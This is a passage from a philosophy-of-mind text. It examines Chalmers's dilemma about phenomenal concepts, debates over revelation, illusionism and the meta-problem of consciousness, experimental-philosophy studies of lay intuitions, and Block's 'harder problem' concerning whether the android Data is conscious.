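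### Chalmers's dilemma

Theories of phenomenal concepts help physicalism only if physical facts can explain why people have such concepts. Otherwise physicalists have replaced the problem of explaining pain with the problem of explaining the concept of pain. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no such theory could both meet this condition and explain the gap.

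Let P again be the whole physical truth, and let C be the claim that people have concepts with whatever features explain the gap, such as having no connections with physical concepts. Chalmers lets physicalists state C without mentioning experience, so that C does not rule out zombies by definition. C has to explain what he calls our epistemic situation. This covers which of our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified, and whether they are trivial or substantial, as Mary's new knowledge seems to be.

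1. Either we can conceive of P without C, or we cannot.
2. If we can, physical facts do not explain C in the way that facts about molecules explain boiling.
3. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have the concepts that C describes.
4. Those zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
5. If they have the concepts but do not share our situation, the concepts do not explain our situation.
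6. So either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

Chalmers's argument assumes only that if we can conceive of one set of facts without another, the first does not make the second fully intelligible. It does not depend on zombies being possible. A posteriori physicalists usually accept this assumption, because it is why they think there is an explanatory gap.

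The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Chalmers supports it by imagining Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. Zombie Mary gains some abilities, such as sorting red things from green ones. Perhaps she also learns that she is "in this state now", as a lost visitor might learn "I am here". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she seems to have nothing further to learn.

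Chalmers then asks what an engineer would expect from a machine built to the quotation theory. The machine can put one of its internal states, N, inside a representation of the form "that state: N". If we replace N with a different state, M, that does the same job, the engineer would not expect the machine to know anything different, since it has no access to what N or M is like in itself. If we instead assume from the start that N is an experience of red, replacing it with an experience of green would change what the subject knows. But this version of the theory assumes the experience that physicalists wanted to explain.

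Balog once suggested that a zombie's knowledge might resemble that of imaginary yogis who can directly recognise some of their own brain states, although those states feel like nothing. Chalmers answers that the yogis would find no explanatory gap. If they called one of these states a "flurg" and then discovered which brain state made them say "flurg", they would have no further question about what a flurg is, whereas people who discover which brain state makes them say "that hurts" do have a further question. If Chalmers is right about the yogis, recognising a state directly is not enough to produce the gap.

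Chalmers concludes from the dilemma that phenomenal concepts give no independent reason to believe that an explanatory gap is compatible with physicalism. He does not claim that the dilemma refutes a posteriori physicalism.

### What the replies concede

Balog accepts both halves of Chalmers's conclusion and denies that they harm physicalism. She describes our concepts of experience both physically, by saying that some of our thoughts contain a certain brain state, and in terms of experience, by saying that those thoughts contain a pain. The physical description follows from P but does not help us understand why Mary learns something substantial, while the description in terms of experience helps but does not follow from P. Balog says a physicalist should expect this, because whether one fact makes another intelligible can depend on how we describe them, and on her view these are two descriptions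 of the same fact.

The claim that pain is a brain state joins the two descriptions, so the explanation is complete only for someone who already believes that claim. Anyone else is left with a second gap, between the physical facts and the concept of pain. Balog concedes that this second gap makes it perfectly reasonable to think that our concepts involve acquaintance with something non-physical. But she points out that Chalmers also relies on a disputed assumption, that such gaps reveal a difference in the world. She calls the result a stalemate, and would settle it by comparing the overall simplicity and explanatory power of the two views.

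That assessment seems fair. It means that physicalists can use phenomenal concepts to show that their view is consistent, but they need the causal argument, or something like it, to show that it is true.

Papineau concedes less about explanation and more about what Mary learns. Chalmers reports that Papineau discusses a being with silicon in place of neurons and no experience, and suggests that its concepts and beliefs would relate to its inner states much as ours relate to our own. So the physical account applies to people and zombies alike. Chalmers replies that Mary then seems to learn little more than "I am in this state". Papineau would presumably reject that description, since he denies that phenomenal concepts are demonstrative. He needs these concepts to explain less than Balog does, because he thinks the feeling of a gap has another source. In his view, they only have to explain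 how Mary could gain a new way of thinking in a purely physical world.

Carruthers and Veillet attack the fourth step more directly by arguing that zombies do share our epistemic situation. They compare us and our zombie twins with people on Earth and their counterparts in a world that has XYZ instead of water. When someone here says "water is refreshing" and a counterpart there says the same, both are right, although they are talking about different liquids. Similarly, when a zombie says "I am conscious", it is talking about the inner states it does have, which Chalmers calls schmenomenal states. Its claim is true, and its reasons are as good as ours. Mary and Zombie Mary gain the same amount of knowledge, but about different things. Zombies are still badly off, because their states do not feel like anything.

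Chalmers had already answered a similar proposal. He allows that we can conceive of a being with some substitute for experience that it knows as well as we know our own experience. But the zombie he conceives of has no such substitute, and he needs only that such a zombie is conceivable. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, agrees that zombies cannot share our situation but objects that this part of the dilemma gets the reason wrong.

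Carruthers and Veillet's best argument avoids this dispute. It concerns Chalmers's zombie twin, Zombie Chalmers, who has isolated concepts of his own inner states and so can think "there might be someone physically just like me who lacks this". He therefore finds it conceivable that he has a zombie twin too, Zombie-Zombie Chalmers. He also thinks there is an explanatory gap and that Mary would learn something. Because he has no experiences, they can't explain why he thinks these things, but his isolated concepts can. Since Chalmers thinks the same things and has the same kind of concepts, the simplest conclusion is that Chalmers's concepts explain his thoughts as well. The argument works even if Zombie Chalmers is wrong about everything, because we would still need to explain why he reasons as he does. Similarly, a child's belief in Santa Claus can explain why the child behaves well in December,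 although Santa Claus doesn't exist.

This seems to explain well why people believe there is a gap, but it may not explain what they know. Chalmers argues that explaining the belief alone would suit physicalists who think the belief is false, but a posteriori physicalists agree with him that Mary really learns something and that zombies really are conceivable. Their explanation also revives the paradox of phenomenal judgement, because it would work equally well if pain felt like nothing. Carruthers and Veillet say that the strategy is a defence against arguments for dualism and was not meant to explain experience itself.

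### Whether having an experience reveals what it is

If a phenomenal concept conceals the physical nature of pain, people must be able to have the concept without fully knowing what pain is. Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin object that someone who feels a pain and attends to it grasps what it is to be in pain, a claim philosophers call revelation. Goff agrees with Kripke that pain, unlike water, has no outward appearance that could hide its nature.

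The strongest version of revelation leads quickly to an argument against physicalism.

1. Someone who attends to a pain is in a position to know everything that being in pain consists in.
2. If pain is C-fibre firing, being in pain consists in having one's C-fibres fire.
3. So if pain is C-fibre firing, someone who attends to a pain is in a position to know that their C-fibres are firing.
4. Nobody can find this out by attending to a pain.
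5. So pain is not C-fibre firing.

A physicalist has to either reject the first step or insist that one can know what pain consists in under one description but not under another. Balog takes the second option. She says the concept reveals the nature of pain in one sense, because the pain itself is present in the thought, but not in another, because the thought does not break the pain down into its physical or functional parts. She suggests that physicalists would do better to speak of an experience being present in a thought than of grasping its essence.

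Nida-Rümelin and Goff mean more than that an experience is present in us, since a digestive process is present in the stomach without anybody grasping what it is. But the claim that attention reveals everything about an experience also looks too strong. Untrained listeners may hear a chord as one sound and learn only with practice to pick out its notes, so an experience can contain more than the person having it notices. Someone might therefore learn one essential fact about pain, that it hurts, and miss others. This weaker claim is harder to deny and does not rule out physicalism. Goff can still ask whether we know what hurting is. A consistent a posteriori physicalist has to say that we don't, at least not in physical terms, which many people will find hard to believe while they are in pain.

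Goff defended a related claim in a five-day debate with the philosopher Walter Veit in February 2026, after Veit published an essay on whether science will ever explain consciousness. Veit collected the exchange that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit 2026). Goff says he does not think that our beliefs about our own experience are infallible, or that we know the nature of consciousness in every creature. He asks whether a neuroscientist blind from birth, who will never know what it is like to see red, lacks knowledge of something about the nature of that experience that science cannot discern from the outside.

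Veit replied that a blind neuroscientist could learn something about the experience of colour by studying the physical processes, and would surely be less clueless than a blind person who had never read any of the research. Veit added that bat researchers such as Donald Griffin have a better idea than most of us of what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a good deal about the quantitative structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know the quality of an experience of red. Veit thought neither of them had really won.

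Veit's point usefully corrects the idea that science can tell us nothing about experience, but it does not answer Goff's question about quality. An a posteriori physicalist can answer it more directly. The blind neuroscientist will never know what it is like to see red, because she lacks an experience that the relevant concept requires. But her science may still describe the nature of red experience fully, in concepts that she has. Goff needs revelation as a premise to rule this out. The blind neuroscientist is not evidence for revelation, since she would be in the same position if red experience had a physical nature that our concept of it did not reveal.

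Revelation is awkward for defenders of phenomenal concepts. If we learn a lot about the nature of experience through these concepts, it is hard to see why we don't learn that it is physical, but if we learn little, it is hard to see why Mary's discovery seems so important. This problem is close to Chalmers's dilemma but doesn't involve zombies.

### Whether there are phenomenal concepts

Some philosophers, including Michael Tye and Derek Ball, deny that Mary gains a new concept. They argue that people can acquire concepts of experience as they acquire most others, by picking up words from people who know how to use them. In *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, Tye had earlier treated the difference between phenomenal and physical concepts as something physicalists could naturally appeal to.

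Their argument applies an example of Tyler Burge's. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis. He has the concept, despite misunderstanding it, because he uses the word as part of a community that includes doctors. Mary can get the concept of the experience of red in the same way, by reading in her room what other people say about it, and she can wonder what that experience is like. When she sees the tomato and says "so this is what it is like", she answers a question she could already ask. If she already had the concept, what she gains cannot be a new concept.

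Defenders of phenomenal concepts usually reply that Mary had the concept of red experience in her room but had not mastered it, just as the patient has not mastered the concept of arthritis. They must then explain what mastery is. The patient can master his concept by reading a medical dictionary, but Mary has already read everything. If mastering hers means knowing what it is like to see red, they are assuming the knowledge they set out to explain.

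The argument seems to count more against a particular account of Mary than against the general idea behind it. Once she has seen red, Mary can think about the experience in a way she could not before, perhaps by attending to an example of it in her own mind. A physicalist could try to use this way of thinking to explain the gap without calling it a concept. But Chalmers's dilemma would still apply, because we can ask whether a zombie could think in that way.

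### A gap that belongs to human minds

Yetter-Chappell accepts that we have phenomenal concepts but denies that they support a posteriori physicalism. She imagines a creature who can match an experience directly with a description of the brain state that it is. She argues that this example works for the other theories of phenomenal concepts as well as for the quotation theory, on which the concept contains the experience. In Perry's version of the pointing theory, the mind already has a file on red and a temporary store containing the experience of red, so one need only add a mechanism that compares them. Even on a theory like Levin's, on which the concept refers to experience directly, some information in the brain must guide people when they recognise an experience, and a differently wired brain could match that information with its knowledge of neuroscience.

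A defender of a posteriori physicalism might say that the creature has different concepts from ours, so her abilities show nothing about what we can conceive. Yetter-Chappell replies that the creature's concept of red experience meets every requirement a theorist could set for a phenomenal concept. It refers to the experience and contains it, and through it she knows what the experience is like. The only difference is that she can connect it with physics. So phenomenal concepts themselves do not prevent the connection, and the obstacle must be how human minds use them.

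She then distinguishes two kinds of ideal reasoner. One is a human who makes no mistakes and has unlimited memory, but who will still find zombies conceivable. The other has the most rational mind any creature could have and, if physicalism is true, will find zombies inconceivable. She argues that only the second kind matters when we try to infer what is possible from what is conceivable, because the limits of the human mind are no guide to what the world could have been like.

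If she is right, Chalmers's dilemma loses its starting point, the claim that zombies are ideally conceivable. Her view is a form of a priori physicalism, but it avoids some of the consequences that make people reject that position. She can agree that Mary would be fooled by the blue banana, that no further neuroscience would stop us conceiving of zombies, and that no human being will ever close the explanatory gap.

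Yetter-Chappell says that, if physicalism is true, the creature would no more wonder why pain is that brain state than we wonder why a thing is identical to itself. Understanding that such a mind might exist does not give us its certainty, and we can still find the identity as puzzling as before.

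## Explaining why the problem seems real

If pain is a brain process, and a creature with a differently wired mind would find nothing odd in that, then so many people find it odd because of something about human minds. Opponents of the no-gap reply can fairly ask what that is. If there is no hard problem, most of the philosophers who answered the question in the PhilPapers survey are wrong, and something must have misled them.

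### The meta-problem

The "meta-problem", as Chalmers named it, is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. People say they cannot see how an ache could be physical, or that somebody might behave just as they do and feel nothing. Saying such things is behaviour, so if brain mechanisms explain all human behaviour, they explain this too. The meta-problem is therefore one of the easy problems, although nobody has solved it.

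Chalmers requires that a solution not mention experience. It may be true that people find experience puzzling because it is puzzling and they notice, but anyone who gives this explanation must first explain experience, which turns the easy problem back into the hard one. A solution should instead describe a mechanism that makes someone judge "I have direct knowledge of something that physics cannot explain", without specifying what the something is. A zombie could make the same judgement by the same mechanism.

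Any intelligent creature needs to keep track of its own states, and it can do this without knowing how its brain works. David Armstrong thought this ignorance was enough to produce the puzzle, and compared it to a stage trick called the headless woman. A sheet covers a woman's head, and because the audience doesn't see a head, it seems to see a woman without one. Similarly, people who look into their own minds do not find brain processes, and Armstrong thought they conclude from this that what they do find is not a brain process.

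Chalmers replies that we do not usually make this mistake. When someone blocks our view of a woman's head, she does not look headless. Most people do not know what happens inside their computers, but they do not take computers to be non-physical. We are also just as ignorant of the mechanisms behind our beliefs. People can report that they believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing how the brain stores the belief, and hardly anyone finds this a deep mystery. Chalmers repeatedly uses the comparison with belief to challenge proposed explanations. It is a good test because a factor that applies equally to beliefs and pains cannot explain why pains are more puzzling.

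Derk Pereboom's proposal does better on this test. People need to see at a glance which surfaces are alike, but the visual system has no access to the physics of reflected light. So it marks surfaces with simple qualities such as redness, which seem to belong to the surfaces, though physicists find no such qualities there. Introspection may mark brain states with simple felt qualities for the same reason. These qualities would seem unlike anything physical because the marks contain no physical information. Beliefs would not need such marks, since we can tell them apart by their content, such as the claim that the cat is on the mat.

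The difficulty is that people are much more willing to accept that colours are illusory than that pains are. Someone who hears that tomatoes are not really red in the way they look will probably find this interesting, but hardly anyone will accept that toothaches do not really hurt. Chalmers's best guess at the reason is that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences, but not with tomatoes or our own beliefs. He acknowledges that this account is in some respects a fuller statement of what needs explaining, and that he still has to explain why we seem to be acquainted with our experiences.

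### Papineau's intuition of distinctness

Papineau noticed that Chalmers's list omits the explanation that people are puzzled because they cannot deduce pain from the physical facts. One would expect Chalmers to include it, since he had traced the hard problem to this conceptual gap for more than twenty years. Papineau thinks the explanation is wrong and is glad that Chalmers left it out.

Papineau's evidence is that other conceptual gaps, such as the one he finds in identities involving names, trouble nobody. Chalmers and Jackson deny that those gaps are as deep as the one between brain and experience. Papineau replies that if so many able philosophers cannot agree on whether the brain-experience gap is special, ordinary people's puzzlement is unlikely to come from sensing that it is.

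Papineau thinks people are puzzled because they are convinced from the start that mind and brain are two things, and so wonder how one produces the other. He calls this conviction the intuition of distinctness. It does not rest on an argument, so an argument won't necessarily remove it. Physicalists may accept on good evidence that pain is C-fibre firing and still feel that it cannot be, much as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

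This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks ordinary people have noticed the conceptual gap. But the gap could puzzle people without their noticing it, as a flat battery can strand a driver who knows nothing about batteries. Papineau would then need his first point, that other gaps don't puzzle people in this way, and this depends on the unsettled question of whether those gaps are of the same kind.

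Papineau also has to explain where the dualist intuition comes from, and he once suggested a fallacy. When we think about pain in terms of how it feels, we call up something a little like pain, but when we think about C-fibres we do not, so we conclude that C-fibres leave out the pain. Chalmers repeats an objection by Pär Sundström. Someone who thinks "pain is my brother's least favourite state" also thinks of pain in two ways, only one of which calls up the feeling, yet easily accepts that both refer to the same state. Papineau is now open to several explanations, which might work together, and leaves psychologists to find out which are correct. So he narrows the meta-problem to the question of why people are intuitive dualists.

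### Functionalists and illusionists

Papineau accepts that there is a conceptual gap but denies that it makes the problem seem real. Functionalists such as Dennett deny that there is a conceptual gap, because they think that being in pain is just being in a state with a certain function. Dennett held that when something looks pink to a person, its looking pink consists only of the person's judging it to be pink and everything that follows from that judgement.

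Some functionalists, including Armstrong, hold that words such as "pain" refer by definition to whatever state plays a certain role. They have particular trouble with the meta-problem. If they were right, it would make no sense to ask whether someone whose brain state plays the role of pain is really in pain. Nagel complained in 1970 that Armstrong's theory left it "a complete mystery" why anyone had ever worried about whether other people have minds. Chalmers similarly argues that if the hard problem were the easy problems in different words, we should not find it so much more worrying.

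Dennett answered that the worry comes from an illusion, which he compared to the icons on a computer screen. There is no folder inside the computer, but the picture of one is useful because it hides what the machine is doing. He thought people have a similarly simplified picture of their own minds, which evolved largely because it helps them communicate. Chalmers likes the comparison but points out that it does not describe the mechanism that produces the illusion.

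Dennett's answer is close to illusionism, which accepts that people ordinarily use "pain" for something more than a function but denies that any such thing exists. Keith Frankish, who named the view, holds that certain brain states cause our reports of experience, and that introspection misrepresents them as having felt qualities. On this view, scientists have to explain the brain states and the misrepresentation, but not the qualities, because there are none. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* (2019), Frankish asks those who reject illusionism what could justify our confidence that there is something further to explain once scientists have explained all our intuitions about consciousness. He expects that any answer would need substantial metaphysics, probably including either dualism or some mysterious inner subjectivity.

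Papineau rejects this choice. He thinks that experience exists and is physical, but that people have false beliefs about it, such as that it is not physical. Chalmers classes this as weak illusionism and says that it does not remove the hard problem, because the problem requires only that there is something it is like to be us, which Papineau accepts. Chalmers concludes that only a strong illusionist, who denies that there is, can make the problem disappear.

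Papineau replies that Chalmers uses "hard problem" in two ways. If it means the intuitions that experience is non-physical, physicalists deny that the intuitions are true. If it means the conceptual gap, physicalists accept the gap and deny that it shows anything about the world. Either way, they can accept that people feel pain. This is a fair answer if the problem can only be one of those two things. But someone who asks why a certain brain process hurts seems to be asking for an explanation, and they can ask for one without believing in dualism or arguing for it.

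### Whether an illusion of pain would hurt

Many people think that illusionism refutes itself. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the illusion is itself an experience. So if pain is an illusion, it must seem to people that they are in pain, and a state that seems to hurt does hurt. The illusion would then be the kind of experience that illusionists say does not exist.

Frankish answers that the illusion is a misrepresentation, not a feeling. A map can show a mountain where there is none without being steep itself. Similarly, introspection can represent a brain state as having a felt quality when nothing, including the representation, has that quality. Chalmers thinks strong illusionism is false but agrees that it is consistent. His example is the belief that we see everything in front of us in full detail, when we see much of it only roughly. People who believe this have no extra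 experience of detail at the edges; they misjudge the experience they do have. Strong illusionists say the same about all experiences.

François Kammerer asks why the charge of inconsistency is so convincing if it is wrong. He thinks the reason lies in how we understand illusions. We think an illusion affects someone just as a correct perception would, except that the thing they seem to perceive is not there. Someone who correctly perceived their own pain would be in pain, so by our usual understanding, an illusion of pain would have to include pain. On Kammerer's account, we would therefore find illusionism absurd even if it were true.

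Chalmers thinks that this explains some of the resistance. But people resist just as strongly when they hear that nobody has any experiences, and that claim does not use the concept of an illusion. He therefore relies on a simpler argument:

1. There are times when somebody is in pain and feels it.
2. There would be no such times if strong illusionists were right.
3. So they are wrong.

An illusionist might reply that people do feel pain in a thin sense, meaning that they register damage and try to avoid it. Chalmers thinks this misses the point, because what seems obvious is that pain hurts. He would respect an illusionist more for denying the first premise, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper. The illusionist can add that illusionism predicts people will find the premise obvious. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence against illusionism is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious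 that they do.

Neither side can persuade the other by repeating its position, and Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of the debate is the more interesting one. He has even said that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist. But an illusionist needs a reason to reject the first premise that is stronger than the evidence a stubbed toe provides for it. The causal argument is not such a reason, because someone can accept it and say that the hurting is a brain process. Illusionism seems attractive mainly to people who want to be physicalists but agree with Chalmers that a felt quality could not be physical.

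### What is lost in putting experience into words

Another explanation of the puzzle, proposed by Andy Clark and colleagues in 2019, starts from the difficulty of describing experiences. They suggested that the brain makes judgments such as "red" and "pain" with great certainty, because an animal that stopped to doubt the red of a predator's beak would not survive long. Intelligent creatures learn to hold such a judgment fixed while they vary their explanations of it. For example, they can remain certain that they see red while considering whether a fountain contains water or vodka, or whether the whole scene is a dream. As a result, they come to treat the redness as a mysterious thing in its own right.

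Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, think this leaves out the role of other people. In their view, humans strongly want others to understand them, and invented gestures, pictures and words to share what goes on inside them. Great apes can tell when they are unsure of something, but they do not make up signs for what their states are like.

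Words convey far less information than the senses. By one estimate, the optic nerve delivers about ten million bits a second. An adult reads about four words a second, or some 190 bits, which is roughly fifty thousand times less. So a description of an English breakfast leaves out nearly everything about having one. On this account, the loss frustrates people, and they keep demanding an explanation that would convey the experience itself. Because no explanation can do that, the demand feels like a hard problem.

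The proposal fits the common remark that experiences can't be put into words. But words also leave out nearly everything about a thunderstorm or a face, and few people conclude that faces are not physical. The puzzle also does not seem to shrink when there is less to describe. A single steady note or a plain sheet of red contains very little information, yet why there is something it is like to hear the note seems as hard to explain as why there is something it is like to eat the breakfast. What words leave out may therefore be a better explanation of why experiences are hard to describe than of why they are hard to explain. Fernando and colleagues claim only to show why people keep asking the question. They say that this "neither proves nor disproves" that there is a gap.

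### Whether ordinary people see a problem

Most of these proposals assume that the puzzle is widespread. Chalmers makes this assumption openly and says he would welcome research to test it. A few experiments suggest that the assumption may be wrong.

*Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Gottlieb and Lombrozo, 2017) reports six studies of what people think science could ever fully explain. Participants judged various features of the mind and said whether the idea of a full scientific explanation made them uncomfortable. The more a feature involved subjective experience, the less they thought science could explain it. According to the radio station WPSU, they thought science was more likely to explain depth perception and touch than pride or love at first sight.

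This is weaker evidence that people see a hard problem than it first appears, because few participants thought any explanation impossible, as Fischer and Sytsma point out in *Zombie Intuitions*. In one of the studies, of people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 7 per cent denied that science could one day fully explain having headaches, and 8 per cent denied it for feeling temperature by touch. The order of difficulty is also not what Chalmers would predict, since there is something it is like both to see depth and to be proud. However, people who expect science to explain headaches may be thinking of what causes them, so the low figures do not prove that people think science will explain why headaches hurt.

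*Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, by Rodrigo Díaz, a philosopher then at the University of Bern, tests this more directly in four studies, all with participants from Mechanical Turk. In the first, 58 people read that neuroscientists had linked pain to activity in one region of the brain, and that the location of the activity within that region determined whether the pain felt throbbing or stabbing. They also read a similar story about water and H2O. They then rated two statements about each story, from 1 for strong disagreement to 6 for strong agreement. For pain, the statements were that the brain activity "fully explained" the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain was "just" that activity.

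About 80 per cent agreed with each statement about pain. The average rating for the explanation of pain, 4.38, was the same as for water. In the second study, with 64 people, Díaz gave some participants only part of the scientific story, or none of it. Agreement about pain stayed at around 80 per cent, although participants were somewhat more willing to agree about water than before.

In the third study, 60 people read that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, and that the relation between them remained controversial. Agreement fell to 47 per cent for the explanation and 57 per cent for the identity. Díaz then looked at the reasons 26 people gave for rejecting the identity. Fifteen expressed something like the philosophers' intuition and fifteen complained that brain science was poor or incomplete, with four doing both. These numbers are rough, because the people sorting the answers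 often disagreed.

The fourth study had 119 participants and added statements that favoured a gap, such as that neural activity could not explain what it is like to feel pain. Of the participants, 41 per cent leaned towards a gap, 48 per cent leaned against it and 11 per cent were in the middle. Those who thought the science in the story was good and fairly complete were less inclined to see a gap. Participants' tendency to reflect and their interest in their own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that people who see a problem are mostly objecting to the science, and takes this as a sign that there is no hard problem.

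The first conclusion is plausible, but the influence could run the other way, because someone who thinks that brain activity could never explain pain may well think poorly of a story in which it does. Díaz tried to rule this out using the measure of interest in one's own feelings. But that measure consisted of statements like the claim that being in touch with emotions is essential, which someone could agree with without ever having attended closely to an ache.

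In a study of the zombie argument, Fischer and Sytsma tested the effect of the word "zombie". They suspected that it makes philosophers' zombies easier to accept, because film zombies already lack consciousness. They recruited English speakers raised in North America, with little or no training in philosophy, by advertising a free personality test. Participants read about scientists who copy a person molecule by molecule. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". Half read about a "zombie" and the rest about a "duplicate", and all then rated statements about what the copy would be like.

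Of 638 suitable participants, 247 passed the checks on attention and understanding. The test of whether people could conceive of a zombie used only the 188 who clearly accepted that the copy matched the original in body and behaviour. The table gives the percentage of these 188 who denied each statement.

| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3 | 20.0 |
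| It would have feelings and an inner life | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| It would be sentient and have sensations | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2 | 22.1 |

The word "zombie" made a clear difference to the first three answers, but the difference in the last could easily be due to chance. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies comes from the word. They add that most people do not find duplicates without consciousness conceivable, so the minority should not trust its judgement. They therefore think the first premise of the zombie argument has no support.

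That goes further than the experiment allows. The story takes place in our own future, and Chalmers believes that a molecular copy made in our world would be conscious, because laws of nature link brains with experience. A participant who said that the duplicate would have feelings might therefore have agreed with him. The only hint that it would not was the phrase "all is dark inside", which some people in an earlier survey had taken to mean full of bad thoughts. Fischer and Sytsma reply that nothing in the story encourages that reading, and that in another study, by Anthony Peressini, only 8 and 12 per cent of students accepted two versions of the possibility that were worded more literally. The effect of the word "zombie" is still a good reason to use "duplicate" in such arguments.

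Other researchers doubt that people without philosophical training even have the concept of experience on which the hard problem depends. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found in 2010 that philosophers mostly denied that a simple robot could see red or feel pain, whereas other people denied that it could feel pain but tended to agree that it could see red. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) extended this work across cultures and concluded that the philosophers' concept is not widespread. Chalmers replies that "see red" can mean "detect red", which a robot can do.

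Together, the experiments make it doubtful that the hard problem is part of common sense. This matters for the meta-problem, because a mechanism shared by all humans would not explain why only some of them are puzzled. Irvine, who does not think there is a hard problem, argues that this variation significantly constrains any solution to the meta-problem. The variation matters less for the hard problem itself. Most people have never wondered why the night sky is dark, but astronomers still had to explain it, since the night sky would be bright in an endless, unchanging universe full of stars.

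### What an explanation of the belief would prove

Suppose that psychologists find out exactly why some people believe in a hard problem. Illusionists could then give what philosophers call a debunking argument, which Chalmers sets out for them:

1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

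People make arguments of the same form against belief in gods, saying that humans would have believed in gods whether or not any existed.

Even if both premises are true, it follows only that the beliefs lack support. Someone who learns that the kitchen clock has stopped at ten past four loses their reason to think it is ten past four, but has not learned that it is some other time. Showing that a belief is false requires evidence about its subject as well as an account of how people came to hold it.

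The argument also affects different beliefs differently. If the hurting of a toe is a brain process that helps cause the belief that the toe hurts, then an explanation of the belief that describes this process is not independent of the hurting, even if it never uses the word "hurting". A physicist could likewise explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing particles, and this would not show that the belief is unjustified, because the particles make up the table. So physicalists who identify pain with a brain process can explain our beliefs about pain without giving anyone a reason to doubt that toes hurt, and they can answer Frankish's challenge without dualism.

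The belief that pain is not physical is much easier to cast doubt on. If any creature that kept track of its own states would come to think they were non-physical, whether or not they were, then our thinking so is no evidence that ours are. Arguments for a metaphysical gap would lose support to the extent that they rely on this intuition. Dualists would also have to explain why a mechanism that doesn't depend on experience happens to produce true beliefs about it.

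Chalmers has answers to this besides his appeal to acquaintance in reply to the argument about the zombie's beliefs. Experience might play the causal role inside the mechanism, as interactionists and Russellian monists think. But he admits that it would still seem lucky that experience plays this role, when something else could have played it and produced the same beliefs. He thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer yet.

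White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that research on the meta-problem will settle anything. Each side can explain why people report a hard problem, and White thinks we cannot tell which explanation is correct without first taking a side. White seems right that the research cannot show the belief in a gap to be false, since a dualist can accept any mechanism psychologists discover and add that experience accompanies it. But it seems the research could still show that the belief is unjustified. If people came to believe in a gap only because of a misleading word, for example, even a dualist would have to admit that their belief was badly founded.

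A full causal account of the belief in a metaphysical gap would leave the belief unsupported without showing that it is false. Physicalists need the causal argument, or another like it, to show that. Someone who has a good argument that pain is physical, and can also explain why it seems not to be, has less reason to treat that appearance as evidence against physicalism.

Some people who believe in a hard problem believe only that nobody has explained why a certain brain process hurts when others do not. Refuting them would take that explanation, not an account of how they came to believe it is missing.

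## What is left to explain if experience is physical

Someone who accepts that the ache in a toe is a brain process can still ask what makes that process an ache, since the process that keeps the heart beating is also physical and nobody feels it. The two main candidate answers are a biological property and a functional one. If pain is a certain chemical state of nerve cells, a creature made of something else cannot be in pain, however it behaves. But anything organised in the right way can be in pain if pain is an inner state with a certain causal role.

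Levine's example of hydraulic visitors raised the difficulty that experiments on human beings cannot show whether experience is a functional property or the physical property that realizes it, since we have both. Block and Papineau have since argued that more data of the usual sort would not remove this difficulty.

### Block's harder problem

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, takes his example from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which a hearing has to decide whether a scientist may dismantle an android officer, Commander Data. Block adds some stipulations. Data matches us in every causal relation among stimuli, mental states and behaviour that common sense knows about, so whatever makes us moan makes him moan. Underneath he is quite different. His brain consists of silicon chips, and the states that do the work of our conscious states have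 nothing physical in common with ours except what both share with a toaster. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. We have no reason to think that such a being is impossible.
2. His functional likeness to us is a reason to think that he is conscious, but we could lose that reason by learning more about him.
3. The fact that he is made differently is not enough to justify believing that he is not conscious.
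4. We have no idea what would justify a belief either way.

The second step does not mean that Data might be faking. Nobody feels the kind of state that regulates the pituitary gland in us. Suppose a state of that kind played the role of pain in some android. The android would behave just as before, but we would have less reason to think it was in pain.

Block admits that he has no argument for the fourth step that he is happy with, and hopes readers will come to find it obvious. He does consider some possible evidence about whether Data has experiences. Connecting a human brain to Data's and seeing through his eyes would not settle the question, because the human brain might supply whatever his lacks. Finding that some laws of human experience apply to him would not settle it either. For example, psychologists have found that the felt strength of a stimulus grows as a fixed power of its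 physical strength. If Data's reports did not follow this rule, we would have to decide whether the rule is about experience or only about nerve cells, and to decide that we would already need to know whether he has experiences.

A physicalist might hope to settle the matter by theory. If Data feels pain, he and we must have something physical in common. It could be the either-or property of having our kind of state or his, or it could be our shared functional organisation. Block thinks that either might be true but that we could not have good reason to believe it. In his view, we accept that water is H2O because the identity explains things, such as why ice floats, and either-or identities do not explain in this way. Molten glass hardens without forming a lattice as ice does, so scientists say that it does something other than freeze, instead of redefining freezing as "forming a lattice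 or hardening like glass".

The functional identity has a different fault. It may explain why pain makes people cry out, since crying out is part of pain's common-sense role. But if psychologists discovered that pain also makes sounds seem higher, that role would not explain it. It would be odd for the well-known effects of pain to have one sort of explanation and its other effects another.

Block concludes that physicalists could have grounds to accept only theories on which experience is a single underlying property that we have and Data lacks. They should therefore presume that Data is not conscious, while admitting that the question is open and that they have no evidence about it. He finds this uncomfortable but not paradoxical, and says one option is to live with it.

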